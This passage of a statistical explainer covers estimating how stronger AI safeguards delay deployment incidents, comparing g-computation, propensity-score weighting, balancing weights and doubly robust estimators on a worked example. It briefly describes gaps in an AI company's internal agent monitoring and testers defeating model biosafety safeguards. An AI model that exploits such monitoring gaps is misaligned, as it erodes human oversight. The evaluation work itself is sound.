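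Anthropic could establish when the attacks took place because the old transcripts still existed. An operator that deletes transcripts after 30 days may never be able to correctly date harms that take longer than that to discover.

### When the safeguard also does the recording

Missed incidents bias the estimate most when the chance of detecting an incident depends on the safeguard's intensity. A strict filter flags more messages than a loose one, and the people who review them find harm that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Deployments with strict filters may therefore have more recorded incidents because they detect a larger share of the incidents that occur.

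The running example shows how large this *detection bias* can be. Raising the intensity of a high-risk deployment from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers its monthly hazard from 0.121 to 0.045. Suppose the operator discovers 30% of incidents at the lower intensity and 90% at the higher one, and never learns of the rest. The hazard of *recorded* incidents is the true hazard multiplied by the chance of discovery:

recorded hazard = (chance of discovery at a) × (true hazard at a).

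This gives 0.036 at the lower intensity and 0.040 at the higher one. The true share of these deployments that go a year without an incident is 23% at intensity 0.5 and 59% at 1.5. The log shows 65% and 62%, so raising the intensity appears to increase the hazard slightly when it actually removes nearly two-thirds of it. Adjusting for context doesn't help, because all of these deployments have the same context.

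If the operator discovered 30% of incidents at both intensities, the error would be milder. Both recorded hazards would be too low by the same factor, so their ratio would still be the true 0.37. The survival probabilities would be too high, at 65% and 85%, and the gap between them would be about 20 percentage points instead of 35. Constant under-detection makes an effective safeguard look less useful in absolute terms, but it doesn't reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

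The chance of discovering an incident probably varies, because operators watch risky traffic more closely. Zvi quotes Anthropic's description of how it monitors its staff's use of its models. One automated monitor reads a 25% sample of the exchanges in which the most common coding agents might take an impactful action. For other internal traffic with signs of tool use, the extra sample is 0.2%. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but Zvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones. Although this is monitoring of internal use and not a safeguard on a customer's bot, a comparison of incident counts between two such streams would mostly reflect how closely the company had examined each.

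In the worst case, one configuration flag turns off both blocking and logging, so the least protected deployments would have the fewest logged incidents.

The best remedy is to find incidents independently of the filter. For a bot that can move money, the accounts will show a missing payment regardless of what the filter flagged. Where no such record exists, the operator can review the same random share of transcripts, say 5%, in every deployment. The chance of discovery is then known and the same at every intensity. However, a 5% sample misses most incidents and may find none if the harm is rare. A bigger sample takes more staff time, and measuring the rate of rare failures in production traffic is itself a hard problem.

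Running the strict filter silently on every deployment, without letting it block messages, makes flags comparable across deployments. But a flag only marks a message as suspicious, so someone still has to check whether harm followed, and has to check equally often in every deployment.

### Studies that already measure time to failure

Several groups have treated AI failure as time-to-event data, but only in tests. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds* has the clearest definition. A model answers the same prompt repeatedly, and an automatic auditor labels each answer safe or unsafe. The *time-to-unsafe-sampling* is the number of answers up to and including the first one labeled unsafe.

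If every answer to a prompt is independent and has the same probability p of being unsafe, the number of answers up to and including the first unsafe one has a geometric distribution. The probability that the first t answers are all safe is (1 − p)^t, and the average time to the first unsafe answer is 1/p answers. If p is one in a million, the average is a million answers, but there is a 10% chance that the first unsafe answer comes within about the first 105,000.

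The geometric formula fails if the answers influence one another, for instance when an attacker rewrites a prompt after each refusal. The paper's method allows for any such dependence. It doesn't try to estimate the time itself, which is hopeless when most prompts never produce an unsafe answer within the budget. It looks for a lower bound L(X), computed from the prompt X, such that

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 90%

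for a new prompt, or whatever percentage the user picks.

The researchers first train a model to predict, for each prompt, the number of answers by which a given fraction of first failures will have happened. These predictions may be poor, so the researchers check them on a second set of prompts. Each of these prompts gets a random limit on the number of answers, drawn with chances that depend only on the prompt. To test a candidate bound, the researchers use the prompts whose limit was high enough to show whether a failure came before the bound. A prompt that had a one-in-five chance of a limit that high counts five times, to stand in for similar prompts that drew lower limits. The researchers then choose the highest bound for which the weighted share of prompts that fail before it stays below 10%.

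The guarantee holds for any model, however bad the first-stage predictions are, but it weakens as the weights grow. With 10,000 prompts in the second set and a largest weight of 2, the paper's formula lowers the promised 90% by about six percentage points, if the user wants 95% confidence that the result isn't due to an unlucky sample. With a largest weight of 10, the reduction is 25 points. The researchers therefore choose the sampling limits to keep the weights small. An operator working from a deployment log can't do this, because the data have already been collected.

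Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, followed conversations instead of repeated answers. They asked nine models 700 exam-style questions and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. They then challenged that answer with up to eight follow-ups, including misleading or rude messages and appeals to experts or emotion. The event is the first wrong answer, and a conversation without one after all eight turns is censored. The data contain 36,951 turns.

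The study matters here mainly because it compares statistical models. A *Cox model* assumes proportional hazards, meaning that a feature such as a sudden change of wording multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn. An *accelerated failure time* model assumes that the feature lengthens or shortens the time to failure by some factor. Li and colleagues scored the forecasts by the integrated Brier score, which is their average squared error over the eight turns, so lower is better. The accelerated failure time models scored about 0.18 and the Cox models about 0.34. Li and colleagues also formally tested the proportional-hazards assumption and found that it fails for key measures of how much the prompts drift.

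The Cox models scored worse than a forecast of 50% for every conversation at every turn, which would score 0.25. Yet they ranked conversations by risk almost as well as the accelerated failure time models, with a concordance of 0.86 to 0.87 against roughly 0.87 (0.5 would be random). Non-proportional hazards alone seem unlikely to have made the probabilities so inaccurate while barely affecting the ranking.

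The winning models' scores may also be inflated because they use summaries of drift over a conversation. Total drift can only grow with each turn, so a summary that covers all the turns up to the failure partly reveals how long the conversation lasted. This might also explain why conversations with more total drift seemed safer in the study, a result Li and colleagues attribute to adaptation. Still, the gap in ranking is separate from the gap in forecasting. The dose-response curve depends on the forecasts, and a model that ranks deployments well can still give a badly wrong survival probability.

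The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures time in hours of expert work. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's testers needed about 40 times as much expert effort to get round the later system's safeguards against biological misuse. They succeeded with both systems, as they had with every system they tested. AISI cautions that a model's willingness to answer is not the same as risk, because the answer may be wrong or of no use to a novice. It also found that safeguards vary widely between providers and between types of harmful request, so the factor of 40 doesn't apply to other systems.

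Of the three, this comes closest to measuring how stronger safeguards affect time to failure, but it compares two whole systems without placing them on a scale of intensity. Also, 40 times the effort need not mean 40 times as long until an incident. Suppose an expert needs one hour to defeat the first system and 40 to defeat the second. The second system never fails if every attacker gives up after ten hours, but both fail within a day if a well-funded group puts in 2,000 hours a month.

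Unlike a deployment log, all three studies use prompts, follow-ups and attackers that researchers chose, so the results depend on how hard the researchers tried and not on how often real users try. The tests also have no operator who gives riskier deployments stronger safeguards. They therefore avoid confounding by context, but their success is no evidence that anyone can remove it from a log. The event in Li and colleagues' study is a wrong answer to an exam question, which is usually not a harm.

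### Which summary of the difference to report

An analyst who has estimated the curve S(t; a) at two intensities can summarize the difference in one or two numbers, such as the survival probability at a fixed time, the restricted mean (the average number of incident-free months up to a cut-off) or the hazard ratio. The table gives all three for the running example, comparing a = 1.5 with a = 0.5. It uses the causal curves, so confounding does not affect the comparison.

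| Months since start | Survival at a = 0.5 | Survival at a = 1.5 | Incident-free months gained so far | Hazard ratio at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 83% | 93% | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 71% | 87% | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 55% | 77% | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| 24 | 40% | 62% | 4.4 | 0.80 |

The hazard ratio keeps drifting toward 1 after month 12 because risky deployments fail first, and sooner under the weaker safeguard. After two years, only about 7% of the deployments still free of incidents at intensity 0.5 are high-risk, compared with 28% at intensity 1.5. If the log ran for many more years, nearly all the survivors at both intensities would be low-risk and the ratio would return to 0.37.

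Fitting a Cox model to such data gives a single hazard ratio, roughly an average over the period when incidents occurred. Two operators with the same safeguard and the same mix of deployments would therefore publish different ratios if one had six months of logs and the other had two years. Someone comparing those ratios might easily conclude that the safeguard wears off.

The survival probabilities and the restricted mean also change with the time chosen, but that time is reported with the result. "Up from 55% to 77% at twelve months" covers all the deployments that started, including those that failed early, and it stays true however long the log runs. The restricted mean is closer to the operator's question about delay. It uses the whole curve up to the cut-off, so it can distinguish between two safeguards that both reach 77% but differ in how early their incidents happen. However, if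 hardly any deployment has been running for 24 months, the log can't support that cut-off, and the 4.4 months in the last row are mostly guesswork.

A fourth option is to measure how long it takes for a given share of deployments to have an incident. In the example, a fifth of them have had one after 3.6 months at intensity 0.5 and after 9.9 months at intensity 1.5. The second time is 2.72 times the first, and the factor would be the same for a tenth or a half of the deployments. Unlike the hazard ratio, this factor doesn't drift here, because the safeguard stretches every deployment's time to an incident by the same factor, as accelerated failure time models assume. The factor could vary too if a safeguard worked better for some deployments than for others. But this option measures the safeguard's effect directly as a change in time, and both times in the example fit inside a one-year log.

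The objections to the hazard ratio are weaker when harms are very rare. Suppose the hazard is 0.001 per month under a loose filter and 0.0004 under a strict one. Few deployments have an incident in the first year, so the mix of survivors barely changes and the ratio stays close to 0.4. The strict filter raises the restricted mean over the year by about 1.3 days, which looks negligible because nearly every deployment gets through the year under either filter (98.8% with the loose one, 99.5% with the strict one). It is probably clearest here to report the ratio along with the number of incidents avoided, about seven a year for every 1,000 deployments.

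## The generalised propensity score and the estimators built on it

Every figure in that table comes from the causal curve, which we know only because we made up the hazards. For a real log, the five premises turn the curve into an average over contexts:

S(t; a) = E[P(T > t | A = a, X)].

An analyst can estimate this average by modeling how incidents depend on intensity and context, or by modeling how operators choose the intensity. The generalised propensity score belongs to the second approach. The first is simpler, so it makes a useful benchmark.

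### Predicting every deployment at one intensity

*G-computation* applies the formula directly. The analyst fits a model that predicts survival from intensity and context, then copies the log and sets every deployment's intensity to a. The model predicts a survival curve for each row of the copy, and the average of those curves is the estimate of S(t; a). For another intensity, the analyst changes the intensity column in the copy, then predicts and averages again.

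At a = 1.5 in the running example, averaging a good model's predictions over the low-risk and high-risk deployments gives the causal 12-month survival of 77%. *Visualizing the (Causal) Effect of a Continuous Variable on a Time-To-Event Outcome* (2022) uses g-computation to show survival across times and doses in one figure, which adds an area colored by dose to the usual plot of survival against time.

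The outcome model has to be right, which is hard to ensure when incidents are scarce. Austin (2019), in *Assessing the performance of the generalized propensity score*, repeats a rule of thumb that a Cox model needs at least ten events for each variable in it. By that rule, a log with 2,000 deployments and 40 incidents supports four variables, though the context might include thirty. A model of how operators choose intensity can adjust for many more variables, because all 2,000 deployments have an intensity, including those that never had an incident.

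### One number in place of the whole context

A deployment's *generalised propensity score*, or GPS, is R = r(A, X), where A is the intensity it received, X is its context, and r(a, x) is the density of intensity a among deployments with context x. The score is a density because any exact intensity, such as 1.5, has probability zero on a continuous scale. If intensity is a count, such as the number of active rules, the score is an ordinary probability. *Inverse Probability Weighting of Count Exposures in the Presence of Missing Data* (2026) gives both definitions.

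Hirano and Imbens proved that if adjusting for the whole context removes confounding, adjusting for this one number does too. Take the intensity 1.5, and gather all the deployments whose contexts give the same density there. They may have little else in common, but every kind of context in the group was equally likely to end up at 1.5. The deployments that did end up there are therefore a fair sample of the group, with the same mix of contexts. If nothing outside the recorded context links intensity to risk, their survival is also what the whole group's survival would have been at 1.5. Repeating this for every value of the density, and averaging the results by the size of each group, gives the curve at 1.5. In symbols,

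β(t; a, r) = P(T > t | A = a, R = r)

S(t; a) = E[β(t; a, r(a, X))].

The groups are valid for only one intensity, so to estimate the curve at 0.5, the analyst has to regroup the deployments by their density at 0.5. This is why the average in the last line is over r(a, X), the score each deployment would have had at the intensity of interest, rather than R, the score at the intensity it received. Hirano and Imbens stress this point, which is easy to get wrong in code.

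They also stress that β, the method's intermediate regression, has no causal meaning. In the running example, the density at intensity 0.5 is 0.80 for low-risk deployments and 0.11 for high-risk ones, and these values are reversed at 1.5. The table illustrates the point with β at 12 months.

| Score | 12-month survival at a = 0.5 | 12-month survival at a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 86% (low-risk deployments) | 59% (high-risk deployments) |
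| 0.11 | 23% (high-risk deployments) | 95% (low-risk deployments) |
| Average over all deployments | 55% | 77% |

A stricter filter seems to cut survival from 86% to 59% when the score is held at 0.80, and to raise it from 23% to 95% when the score is held at 0.11. Neither change is an effect of the filter, because each comparison compares one risk group with the other. The column averages are still exactly right, because at each intensity half of all deployments would have a score of 0.80 and half a score of 0.11.

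Averaging over the received scores would be a mistake here. A deployment that ran at intensity 1.0 has a received score of 0.48, but no deployment of either kind has a score of 0.48 at intensity 1.5, so the regression would have to extrapolate a survival probability for a group that doesn't exist.

Hirano and Imbens give an artificial example in which the regression equals the dose plus the score, so it rises by one for each unit of dose at any fixed score. The true dose-response curve is a + 1/(1 + a)², where a is the dose, and its slope at a dose of zero is −1. Using the regression's slope as the effect of the dose would therefore give the wrong sign at that point.

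### The procedure, and what it did with the lottery data

Applied to deployments, Hirano and Imbens's procedure has four steps.

1. Regress intensity on context. This gives each deployment a predicted intensity m(X), and the residuals give a standard deviation σ. Assume that actual intensities follow a normal distribution around the prediction.
2. Compute each deployment's score, R = exp(−(A − m(X))² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²).
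3. Regress the outcome on A and R, including their squares and their product.
4. Choose an intensity a. For every deployment, put a and r(a, X) into the fitted equation in place of A and R, then average the predictions.

Repeating the last step over a grid of intensities traces the curve. The confidence intervals come from the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and repeats the whole analysis on each, so they also reflect uncertainty in the score. If the operator drew intensities by lottery, the score would be the same for every deployment at a given intensity, and the third step could not separate the score's contribution from the intensity's, though the average in the fourth step would still be correct.

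They applied the method to the 237 lottery winners described earlier, whose prizes were correlated with their backgrounds. Prizes were highly skewed, so they modeled the logarithm of the prize, with 13 background characteristics as predictors.

They then checked whether adjusting for the score balanced the winners' characteristics. They sorted the winners into three groups by prize size and tested whether each characteristic had the same average inside and outside each group, 39 tests in all. Before adjustment, 14 or 16 of the t-statistics were beyond 1.96 in absolute value (the draft gives both counts). After adjustment, two were, which is about what chance would produce. However, the four largest remaining t-statistics all belong to the group of 52 winners with the biggest prizes, so the adjustment worked least well at the highest doses.

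One of the balance tests is a little less reassuring in its details. Winners of small prizes were on average 3.1 years younger than the rest. To adjust for the score, Hirano and Imbens divided all the winners into five blocks according to their density at a typical small prize, compared ages within each block, and averaged the differences. The average was only 0.1 years, but the five differences were −5.5, −3.2, 8.2, 4.7 and 0.4 years. The first has a standard error of 2.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The average is near zero partly because a real imbalance in one block cancelled differences in the others.

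In these estimates, an extra dollar of yearly prize money reduced later yearly earnings by ten cents for people getting $10,000 a year and by two cents for people getting $100,000. Ordinary regression gave a much flatter pattern, from five cents to four. Tübbicke (2020), in *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments*, reanalyzed 201 of these winners with several kinds of weights and again found that earnings fell as prizes grew. But the slope was distinguishable from zero only for prizes between roughly $20,000 and $90,000, so the contrast between $10,000 and $100,000 rests on the two ends of the scale, where the data are least informative.

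### Weighting the deployments instead

The score can also serve as a weight. The *stabilised weight* of a deployment is

w = f(A) / r(A, X),

where f is the overall density of intensity, ignoring context. A deployment whose intensity is unusual for its context gets a large weight, because it has to stand in for similar deployments that ran at other intensities.

At a = 1.5 in the running example, r is 0.108 for low-risk deployments and 0.798 for high-risk ones. The groups are equally large, so f is the average of the two, 0.453. The weights are

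low-risk: 0.453 / 0.108 = 4.19

high-risk: 0.453 / 0.798 = 0.57.

Of the deployments that ran at intensity 1.5, about 12% were low-risk and 88% high-risk. Weighting the low-risk deployments by 4.19 and the high-risk ones by 0.57 makes each group 50% of the weighted total, the same as in the whole population. The weighted 12-month survival is therefore the causal 77% instead of the observed 63%. At intensity 0.5, the low-risk deployments get the weight of 0.57 and the high-risk ones get 4.19.

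The numerator f(A) is the same for every deployment at a given intensity, so it doesn't affect the mix of contexts at that intensity. It matters when an analyst fits one model across all intensities. Zhao, van Dyk and Imai (2020), in *Propensity score-based methods for causal inference in observational studies with non-binary treatments*, point out that with a continuous dose the plain weight 1/r has infinite variance, and in their simulations it often produced very unstable curves. Stabilised weights reduce this problem, although a few of them can still be extremely large.

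### Adapting both methods to survival times

Hirano and Imbens's outcome was earnings, which are known for everyone in the regression. For censored times, Austin replaces the outcome regression with a Cox model. The first version includes the intensity and the score:

log h(t) = log h₀(t) + b₁A + b₂R.

Here h is the hazard and h₀ is a baseline hazard estimated from the data. The analyst then predicts a survival curve for every deployment at intensity a, using r(a, X) as the score, and averages the curves. In the second version, intensity is the only covariate in the Cox model, and each deployment counts in proportion to its stabilised weight.

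As written, the first version would leave most of the confounding in place in the running example. A high score marks a low-risk deployment at intensity 0.5 and a high-risk one at 1.5, so a higher score should lower the predicted hazard at 0.5 and raise it at 1.5. A single coefficient b₂ can't do both, and the two effects largely cancel. The model needs at least a product term between intensity and score, which Austin included when analyzing data from real patients.

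In the second version, weighting restores the half-and-half mixture of risk groups, but the hazard ratio in that mixture drifts over time, as shown earlier, so a Cox model doesn't fit it. *The additive hazard estimator is consistent for continuous-time marginal structural models* (2018) raises the general concern that a Cox model for a reweighted population restricts how the data could have arisen, in ways that statisticians don't properly understand. An analyst with enough data can avoid assuming a Cox model by computing a weighted Kaplan–Meier curve from deployments with intensities close to 1.5.

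The weighted Kaplan–Meier curve can still be biased if censoring depends on context. Suppose operators retire half of the high-risk deployments after six months, for reasons unrelated to how close each one is to an incident. The premise about censoring holds, because retirement is unrelated to risk given the context. But the curve pools the contexts, so after six months it includes too few high-risk deployments. At a = 1.5, it gives a 12-month survival of 80% instead of 77%. We can correct this with a second weight, equal to one over the probability that a deployment with that context and intensity is still under observation. G-computation doesn't need the second weight because its model already includes the context.

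### Austin's simulations

Austin tested these methods on artificial data that resembled the records of 10,007 heart-attack patients in Ontario. The dose was the average income of a patient's neighborhood and the outcome was the time to death. Austin generated a population of a million people, which made it possible to compute the true curves, and then drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people at each of six strengths of confounding. The measure of strength was R², the share of the variation in dose that 34 background characteristics explained, and it ran from 0.1 to 0.6. (In the running example, the risk group explains half of the variation in intensity, so the confounding there is near the top of this range.)

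G-computation had almost no bias and varied the least from sample to sample. Austin notes that this is unsurprising, because the outcome model was the one that had generated the data. No operator will know the model that generated their data. The two GPS methods had modest bias, which was largest at the extreme doses. Adjusting for the score generally did slightly better than weighting, and weighting gave the most variable estimates once R² reached 0.2.

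Oddly, the bias of the GPS methods tended to shrink as confounding got stronger, probably at least partly because of the study's design. Austin raised R² by reducing the random variation in the dose while leaving the effects of the background characteristics unchanged. The standard deviation of the dose was therefore only about 40% as large at an R² of 0.6 as at 0.1, and even the "extreme" doses were fairly close to the average. Operators can't infer from this result that the GPS works better when riskier deployments get much stronger safeguards.

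The methods disagreed on the real patients. Across the nine deciles of neighborhood income, estimated one-year survival varied by 3.9 percentage points when Austin adjusted for the score, by 0.9 with g-computation and by 0.6 with weighting. Nobody knows the true figure. About a fifth of these patients died within the year, so the methods disagreed even with some 2,000 events, far more than most incident logs will contain.

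### Why a correct score can still give a wrong curve

Zhao and colleagues found that Hirano and Imbens's method can fail even when the model of the dose is correct. They designed an easy test that any reasonable method should pass, with 2,000 observations, a single background characteristic, a dose that tended to follow that characteristic, and no effect of the dose. A naive regression gives a slope of about 5 instead of zero. Hirano and Imbens's method, given the correct density for the dose, still produced a curve only slightly different from the naive one.

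The problem is in the regression of the outcome on dose and score. The score measures how unusual an intensity is for a context, but not whether it is unusually high or low. Two deployments at 1.0 have the same score if their contexts predict 0.4 and 1.6, though the second is probably much riskier. The theorem still holds, because it requires only the correct average outcome for each combination of dose and score. But that average can curve sharply as the dose changes, and a quadratic equation is not flexible enough to fit it. When Zhao and colleagues used a more flexible regression, the estimates improved a little but showed a spurious wave.

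Stabilised weights did better than the score-based regressions over the first three simulations taken together, although they too gave wrong estimates in the simplest one. A different summary of the context worked best overall. Imai and van Dyk (2004) call it the *propensity function* in *Causal Inference With General Treatment Regimes*. It is the whole distribution of the dose given the context, and if that distribution is normal with a constant spread, the predicted dose m(X) identifies it. In the running example, m(X) is 0.5 for every low-risk deployment and 1.5 for every high-risk one, whatever intensity they received. It therefore separates the two groups and, unlike the score, means the same thing at every intensity.

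The analyst fits a flexible regression of the outcome on A and m(X), sets A to the intensity of interest for every deployment, and averages the predictions. This greatly improved the estimates in the easy test. Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on simulated medical costs attached to the records of 9,073 real smokers. The estimates followed the true curve closely up to about 20 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year), then drifted back towards the naive estimate.

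Imai, van Dyk and Zhao could anticipate this from a scatter plot of actual against predicted smoking, drawn before they looked at any costs. Above 20 pack-years, the data contained almost nobody whose background predicted light smoking. An operator can draw the same plot for filter strictness. Imai and van Dyk were testing their own idea, and the outcomes had no censoring. Even so, the main advice is to be wary of every method for estimating a full dose-response curve from observational data, including theirs.

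### When the model of the dose is wrong

Weights depend heavily on the dose model because they use its density at intensities that are rare for a context. A low-risk deployment at intensity 1.5 is two standard deviations above the mean for low-risk deployments, so its weight comes from the tail of the distribution, where there are few observations to check the model against. *Analysis of Longitudinal Studies With Repeated Outcome Measures* warns that a slight error in the tails can change the weights a great deal.

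Suppose the analyst in the running example gets the average intensity right for both groups but puts the standard deviation at 0.7 instead of 0.5. At a = 1.5, a low-risk deployment should count 7.4 times as much as a high-risk one, but with the wrong standard deviation it counts only 2.8 times as much. The estimated 12-month survival is then 68%, closer to the confounded 63% than to the true 77%. The damage will vary by case. When Zhao and colleagues fitted a dose model with the wrong spread, it affected the variance of the weighted curves more than their bias.

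The analyst can check whether the weights worked. If they have removed confounding by recorded context, intensity should no longer be correlated with any recorded feature in the weighted data. In the running example, the correlation between intensity and being high-risk is 0.71 before weighting and zero after weighting with the correct weights. Tübbicke cites a common rule of thumb that correlations below 0.1 are good enough. Significance tests are less suitable because they can miss an imbalance when there are too few observations, as Zhao and colleagues note.

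This check matters because weighting sometimes makes balance worse. Fong, Hazlett and Imai (2018), in *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score for a Continuous Treatment*, studied whether political advertising increases campaign donations, using 16,265 American zip codes that received between zero and 22,380 advertisements. They first fitted a normal model to a transformed count of advertisements by maximum likelihood, the standard approach. They measured overall imbalance with the F-statistic from a regression of the dose on all the background characteristics, which is close to zero when the two are unrelated. It rose from 29.3 in the raw data to 215.3 after weighting, and the correlation between advertising and population density went from −0.09 to 0.41.

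A likely reason is that 12% of the zip codes received no advertisements, and no transformation can turn a spike at zero into a normal distribution. Deployment logs will often have the same spike because many safeguards are off. An operator who used the standard normal model without checking balance could end up with more confounding than before.

### Weights that aim at balance directly

The dose model is only a means of getting balance, so Fong and colleagues targeted balance directly. Their *covariate balancing* version keeps the normal model but chooses its coefficients so that the weighted correlation between the dose and every characteristic is zero, even if other coefficients would fit the doses better. In the advertising data, the F-statistic fell to less than 0.001. A second version drops the dose model and searches for the weights directly. It can fail to find a solution when there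 are many characteristics or they predict the dose strongly, so it allows a small imbalance. It brought the F-statistic down to 0.4.

The choice of weights also changed the estimated effect of 1,000 advertisements on donations, which was more than 20 times as large with weights from boosting, a machine-learning method, as with maximum-likelihood weights. The 95% interval included zero with both of Fong and colleagues' own methods. It had excluded zero in the original study, which treated the dose as yes-or-no by splitting the zip codes at 1,000 advertisements.

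*Entropy balancing*, which Tübbicke extended to continuous doses, also skips the dose model. It starts from equal weights and changes them as little as possible, subject to a few constraints. With A and X measured from their averages, the problem is to minimize

Σ w ln(w / q)

where q is the starting weight, while keeping Σw = 1, ΣwA = 0, ΣwX = 0 and ΣwAX = 0. The second and third constraints keep the average intensity and the average context as they were, and the last one removes the correlation. The problem has a single best solution whenever the constraints are compatible, so a computer finds it quickly. In the running example, the weights at a = 1.5 come out at 4.48 for low-risk deployments and 0.61 for high-risk ones. Both are slightly larger than the stabilised weights but in the same proportion, so they give the same 77%.

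Tübbicke compared the main kinds of weights on simulated data with ten background characteristics. Entropy balancing removed the correlations between dose and these characteristics even when selection into high doses was strong, and its estimates had the smallest typical error in every scenario. The scenarios somewhat favoured it, because the true dose-response relation was always a straight line. In real survey data from 9,408 smokers, entropy balancing also eliminated the average correlation between smoking and the background characteristics, whereas standard weights raised it from 12% to 16%. The parametric covariate balancing method reduced most of the correlations but gave one person almost 13% of the total weight, compared with a maximum of 0.41% under entropy balancing.

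Zero correlation removes bias only if the outcome depends on the recorded features in a simple enough way. In simulations by Fong and colleagues, their methods still worked when only the dose model was wrong, but every method they tried failed when one characteristic affected both dose and outcome through its square. An operator who suspects that risk rises steeply with traffic should therefore balance the square or the logarithm of traffic too.

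Entropy balancing can also leave bias even if the only feature is a yes-or-no label for high risk. Suppose the standard deviation of intensity is 0.5 among low-risk deployments, as before, but 1.0 among high-risk ones. Entropy balancing would give both groups an average intensity of 1.0, so the correlation between the label and intensity would be exactly zero. But high-risk deployments would make up 33% of the weighted total at intensity 1.0 and 69% at 2.0, because their intensities would still be more spread out. Comparing those two intensities would make the stronger safeguard look worse than it is, and the usual balance check would not detect the problem. Adding a constraint on the square of intensity would fix this case.

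*Independence weights for causal inference with continuous treatments* (2021) chooses weights that minimize a measure of distance between the weighted data and data in which dose and context are fully independent, so the weights also account for differences in spread and shape. *Weighted Spline-Expanded Networks with Distributional Balancing for Continuous Treatment Effects* (2026) uses weights of this kind with a neural network, and notes that they need no model of the dose. With thirty recorded features and a few hundred deployments, no set of weights can make dose and context fully independent, so the result will still be approximate.

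The evidence for balancing weights comes from outcomes without censoring, such as earnings and donations. But the weights depend only on intensity and context, so an operator can use them in a weighted survival curve. For the same reason, the analyst can compare several sets of weights and choose one before looking at any incident dates, which removes the temptation to pick the set that makes the safeguard look best.

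## Doubly robust estimation of the whole curve

G-computation needs a correct model of incidents, and weighting needs a correct model of how operators choose the intensity. An analyst can seldom be sure that either model is correct. A *doubly robust* estimator uses both and is consistent if at least one is correct, meaning that its estimate approaches the true curve as the log grows. Statisticians first developed such estimators for yes-or-no treatments, and they are harder to construct for a continuous dose.

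### Borrowing from nearby intensities

If a filter is either on or off, an operator with 2,000 deployments may have 1,000 in each group. On a continuous scale, perhaps none of the 2,000 ran at exactly 1.5, so an estimate at 1.5 has to use deployments at similar intensities. In the running example, about 360 would fall between 1.3 and 1.7, and about 90 between 1.45 and 1.55. Narrowing the window makes the estimate noisier because it leaves fewer deployments, while widening it adds intensities where survival is different, which biases the estimate wherever the curve bends.

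With more data, the analyst can use a narrower window. If the curve is smooth and the log grows 32-fold, the best window is half as wide. It then contains 16 times as many deployments, so random error falls to a quarter. The smoothing bias is proportional to the square of the width, so it also falls to a quarter. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of deployments, instead of the usual n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes nearly six times as many deployments instead of four, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 316 times as many instead of 100.

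An analyst could recover the faster rate by assuming that the curve is a straight line, but the estimate would then be a straight line whatever the curve's true shape.

### One pseudo-outcome for each deployment

In *Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects*, Kennedy, Ma and colleagues (2015) combine the two models without assuming a shape for the curve. To explain their method, we leave censoring aside for now and let Y be 1 if a deployment went 12 months without an incident and 0 if it didn't.

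1. Fit a model of intensity given context, and use it to compute each deployment's stabilised weight, ŵ.
2. Fit a model of the outcome, which predicts survival Ŝ(12 | a, X) for any intensity and context. Average its predictions over all contexts to get the g-computation curve, Ŝ(12; a).
3. Give each deployment a *pseudo-outcome*, ξ = ŵ × (Y − Ŝ(12 | A, X)) + Ŝ(12; A).
4. Smooth the pseudo-outcomes against intensity. For the estimate at 1.5, for example, fit a straight line to the pseudo-outcomes in a window around 1.5, counting the nearest ones most, and read off its height at 1.5.

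The second term of the pseudo-outcome is the g-computation estimate at the deployment's own intensity. The first term corrects this estimate using the weighted difference between the observed outcome and the model's prediction. To choose the width of the window, the analyst can predict each pseudo-outcome from the others at several widths and compare the errors.

If both models are right in the running example, deployments at intensity 1.5 get these pseudo-outcomes:

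| Deployment at 1.5 | No incident in 12 months | Incident in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.99 | −3.21 |
| High-risk | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Only the averages of these values matter, so it isn't a problem that a single deployment can have an impossible survival probability of −3.21. About 95% of the low-risk deployments and about 59% of the high-risk ones get through the year, but the values average 0.77 in both groups. The overall average therefore doesn't depend on the mix of risk, and smoothing gives the causal survival probability of 77% even though 88% of the deployments at this intensity are high-risk.

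One incident in an unusual deployment can move the estimate a lot, as the −3.21 shows. In a small log, the curve may go below 0% or above 100%. Kennedy and colleagues suggest variants that prevent this, such as fitting a logistic curve in the last step.

In *Doubly robust dose-response estimation for continuous treatments*, Graham, McCoy and Stephens (2015) instead divide the doses into ranges. For each range, they add the inverse of a propensity score to the outcome regression as an extra variable. They then fit a polynomial through the estimated averages for the ranges, so the final curve is accurate only if the polynomial closely matches the true curve.

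### Why one wrong model does no harm

Consider the deployments at intensity a. Within one kind of context, the outcome model is off by S − Ŝ on average, where S is the true survival probability S(12 | a, X) and Ŝ is the prediction. Compared with its share of the whole population, each kind of context appears at this intensity 1/w times as often, where w is the correct weight. The analyst multiplies by ŵ, so the correction term averages E[(ŵ/w)(S − Ŝ)]. The g-computation term falls short of the true curve by E[S − Ŝ]. Putting the two together,

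average of ξ at a = S(12; a) + E[(S − Ŝ) × (ŵ/w − 1)].

The last term is the error. Its factor S − Ŝ is zero if the outcome model is correct, and its factor ŵ/w − 1 is zero if the weights are correct, so the error is zero if either is correct.

Suppose the outcome model ignores the risk groups and predicts the observed 63% for every deployment at 1.5. With the correct weights, the corrections add 14 percentage points on average, for an estimate of 77%. If instead the outcome model is right but the weights come from the earlier dose model with a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the doubly robust estimate is still 77%, whereas weighting alone gave 68%. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 67%, which is no better than weighting alone.

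Because the two models' errors multiply, the resulting error is also small when both models are only slightly wrong. If every prediction is off by 10 percentage points and every weight by 10%, the resulting error is at most one percentage point. Kennedy and colleagues show that if the errors of both models shrink faster than n^(−1/5), the estimated curve is, in large samples, about as accurate as if the analyst had known both models exactly. For a yes-or-no treatment, the errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The models can be less accurate when estimating a curve because the curve estimate itself converges more slowly.

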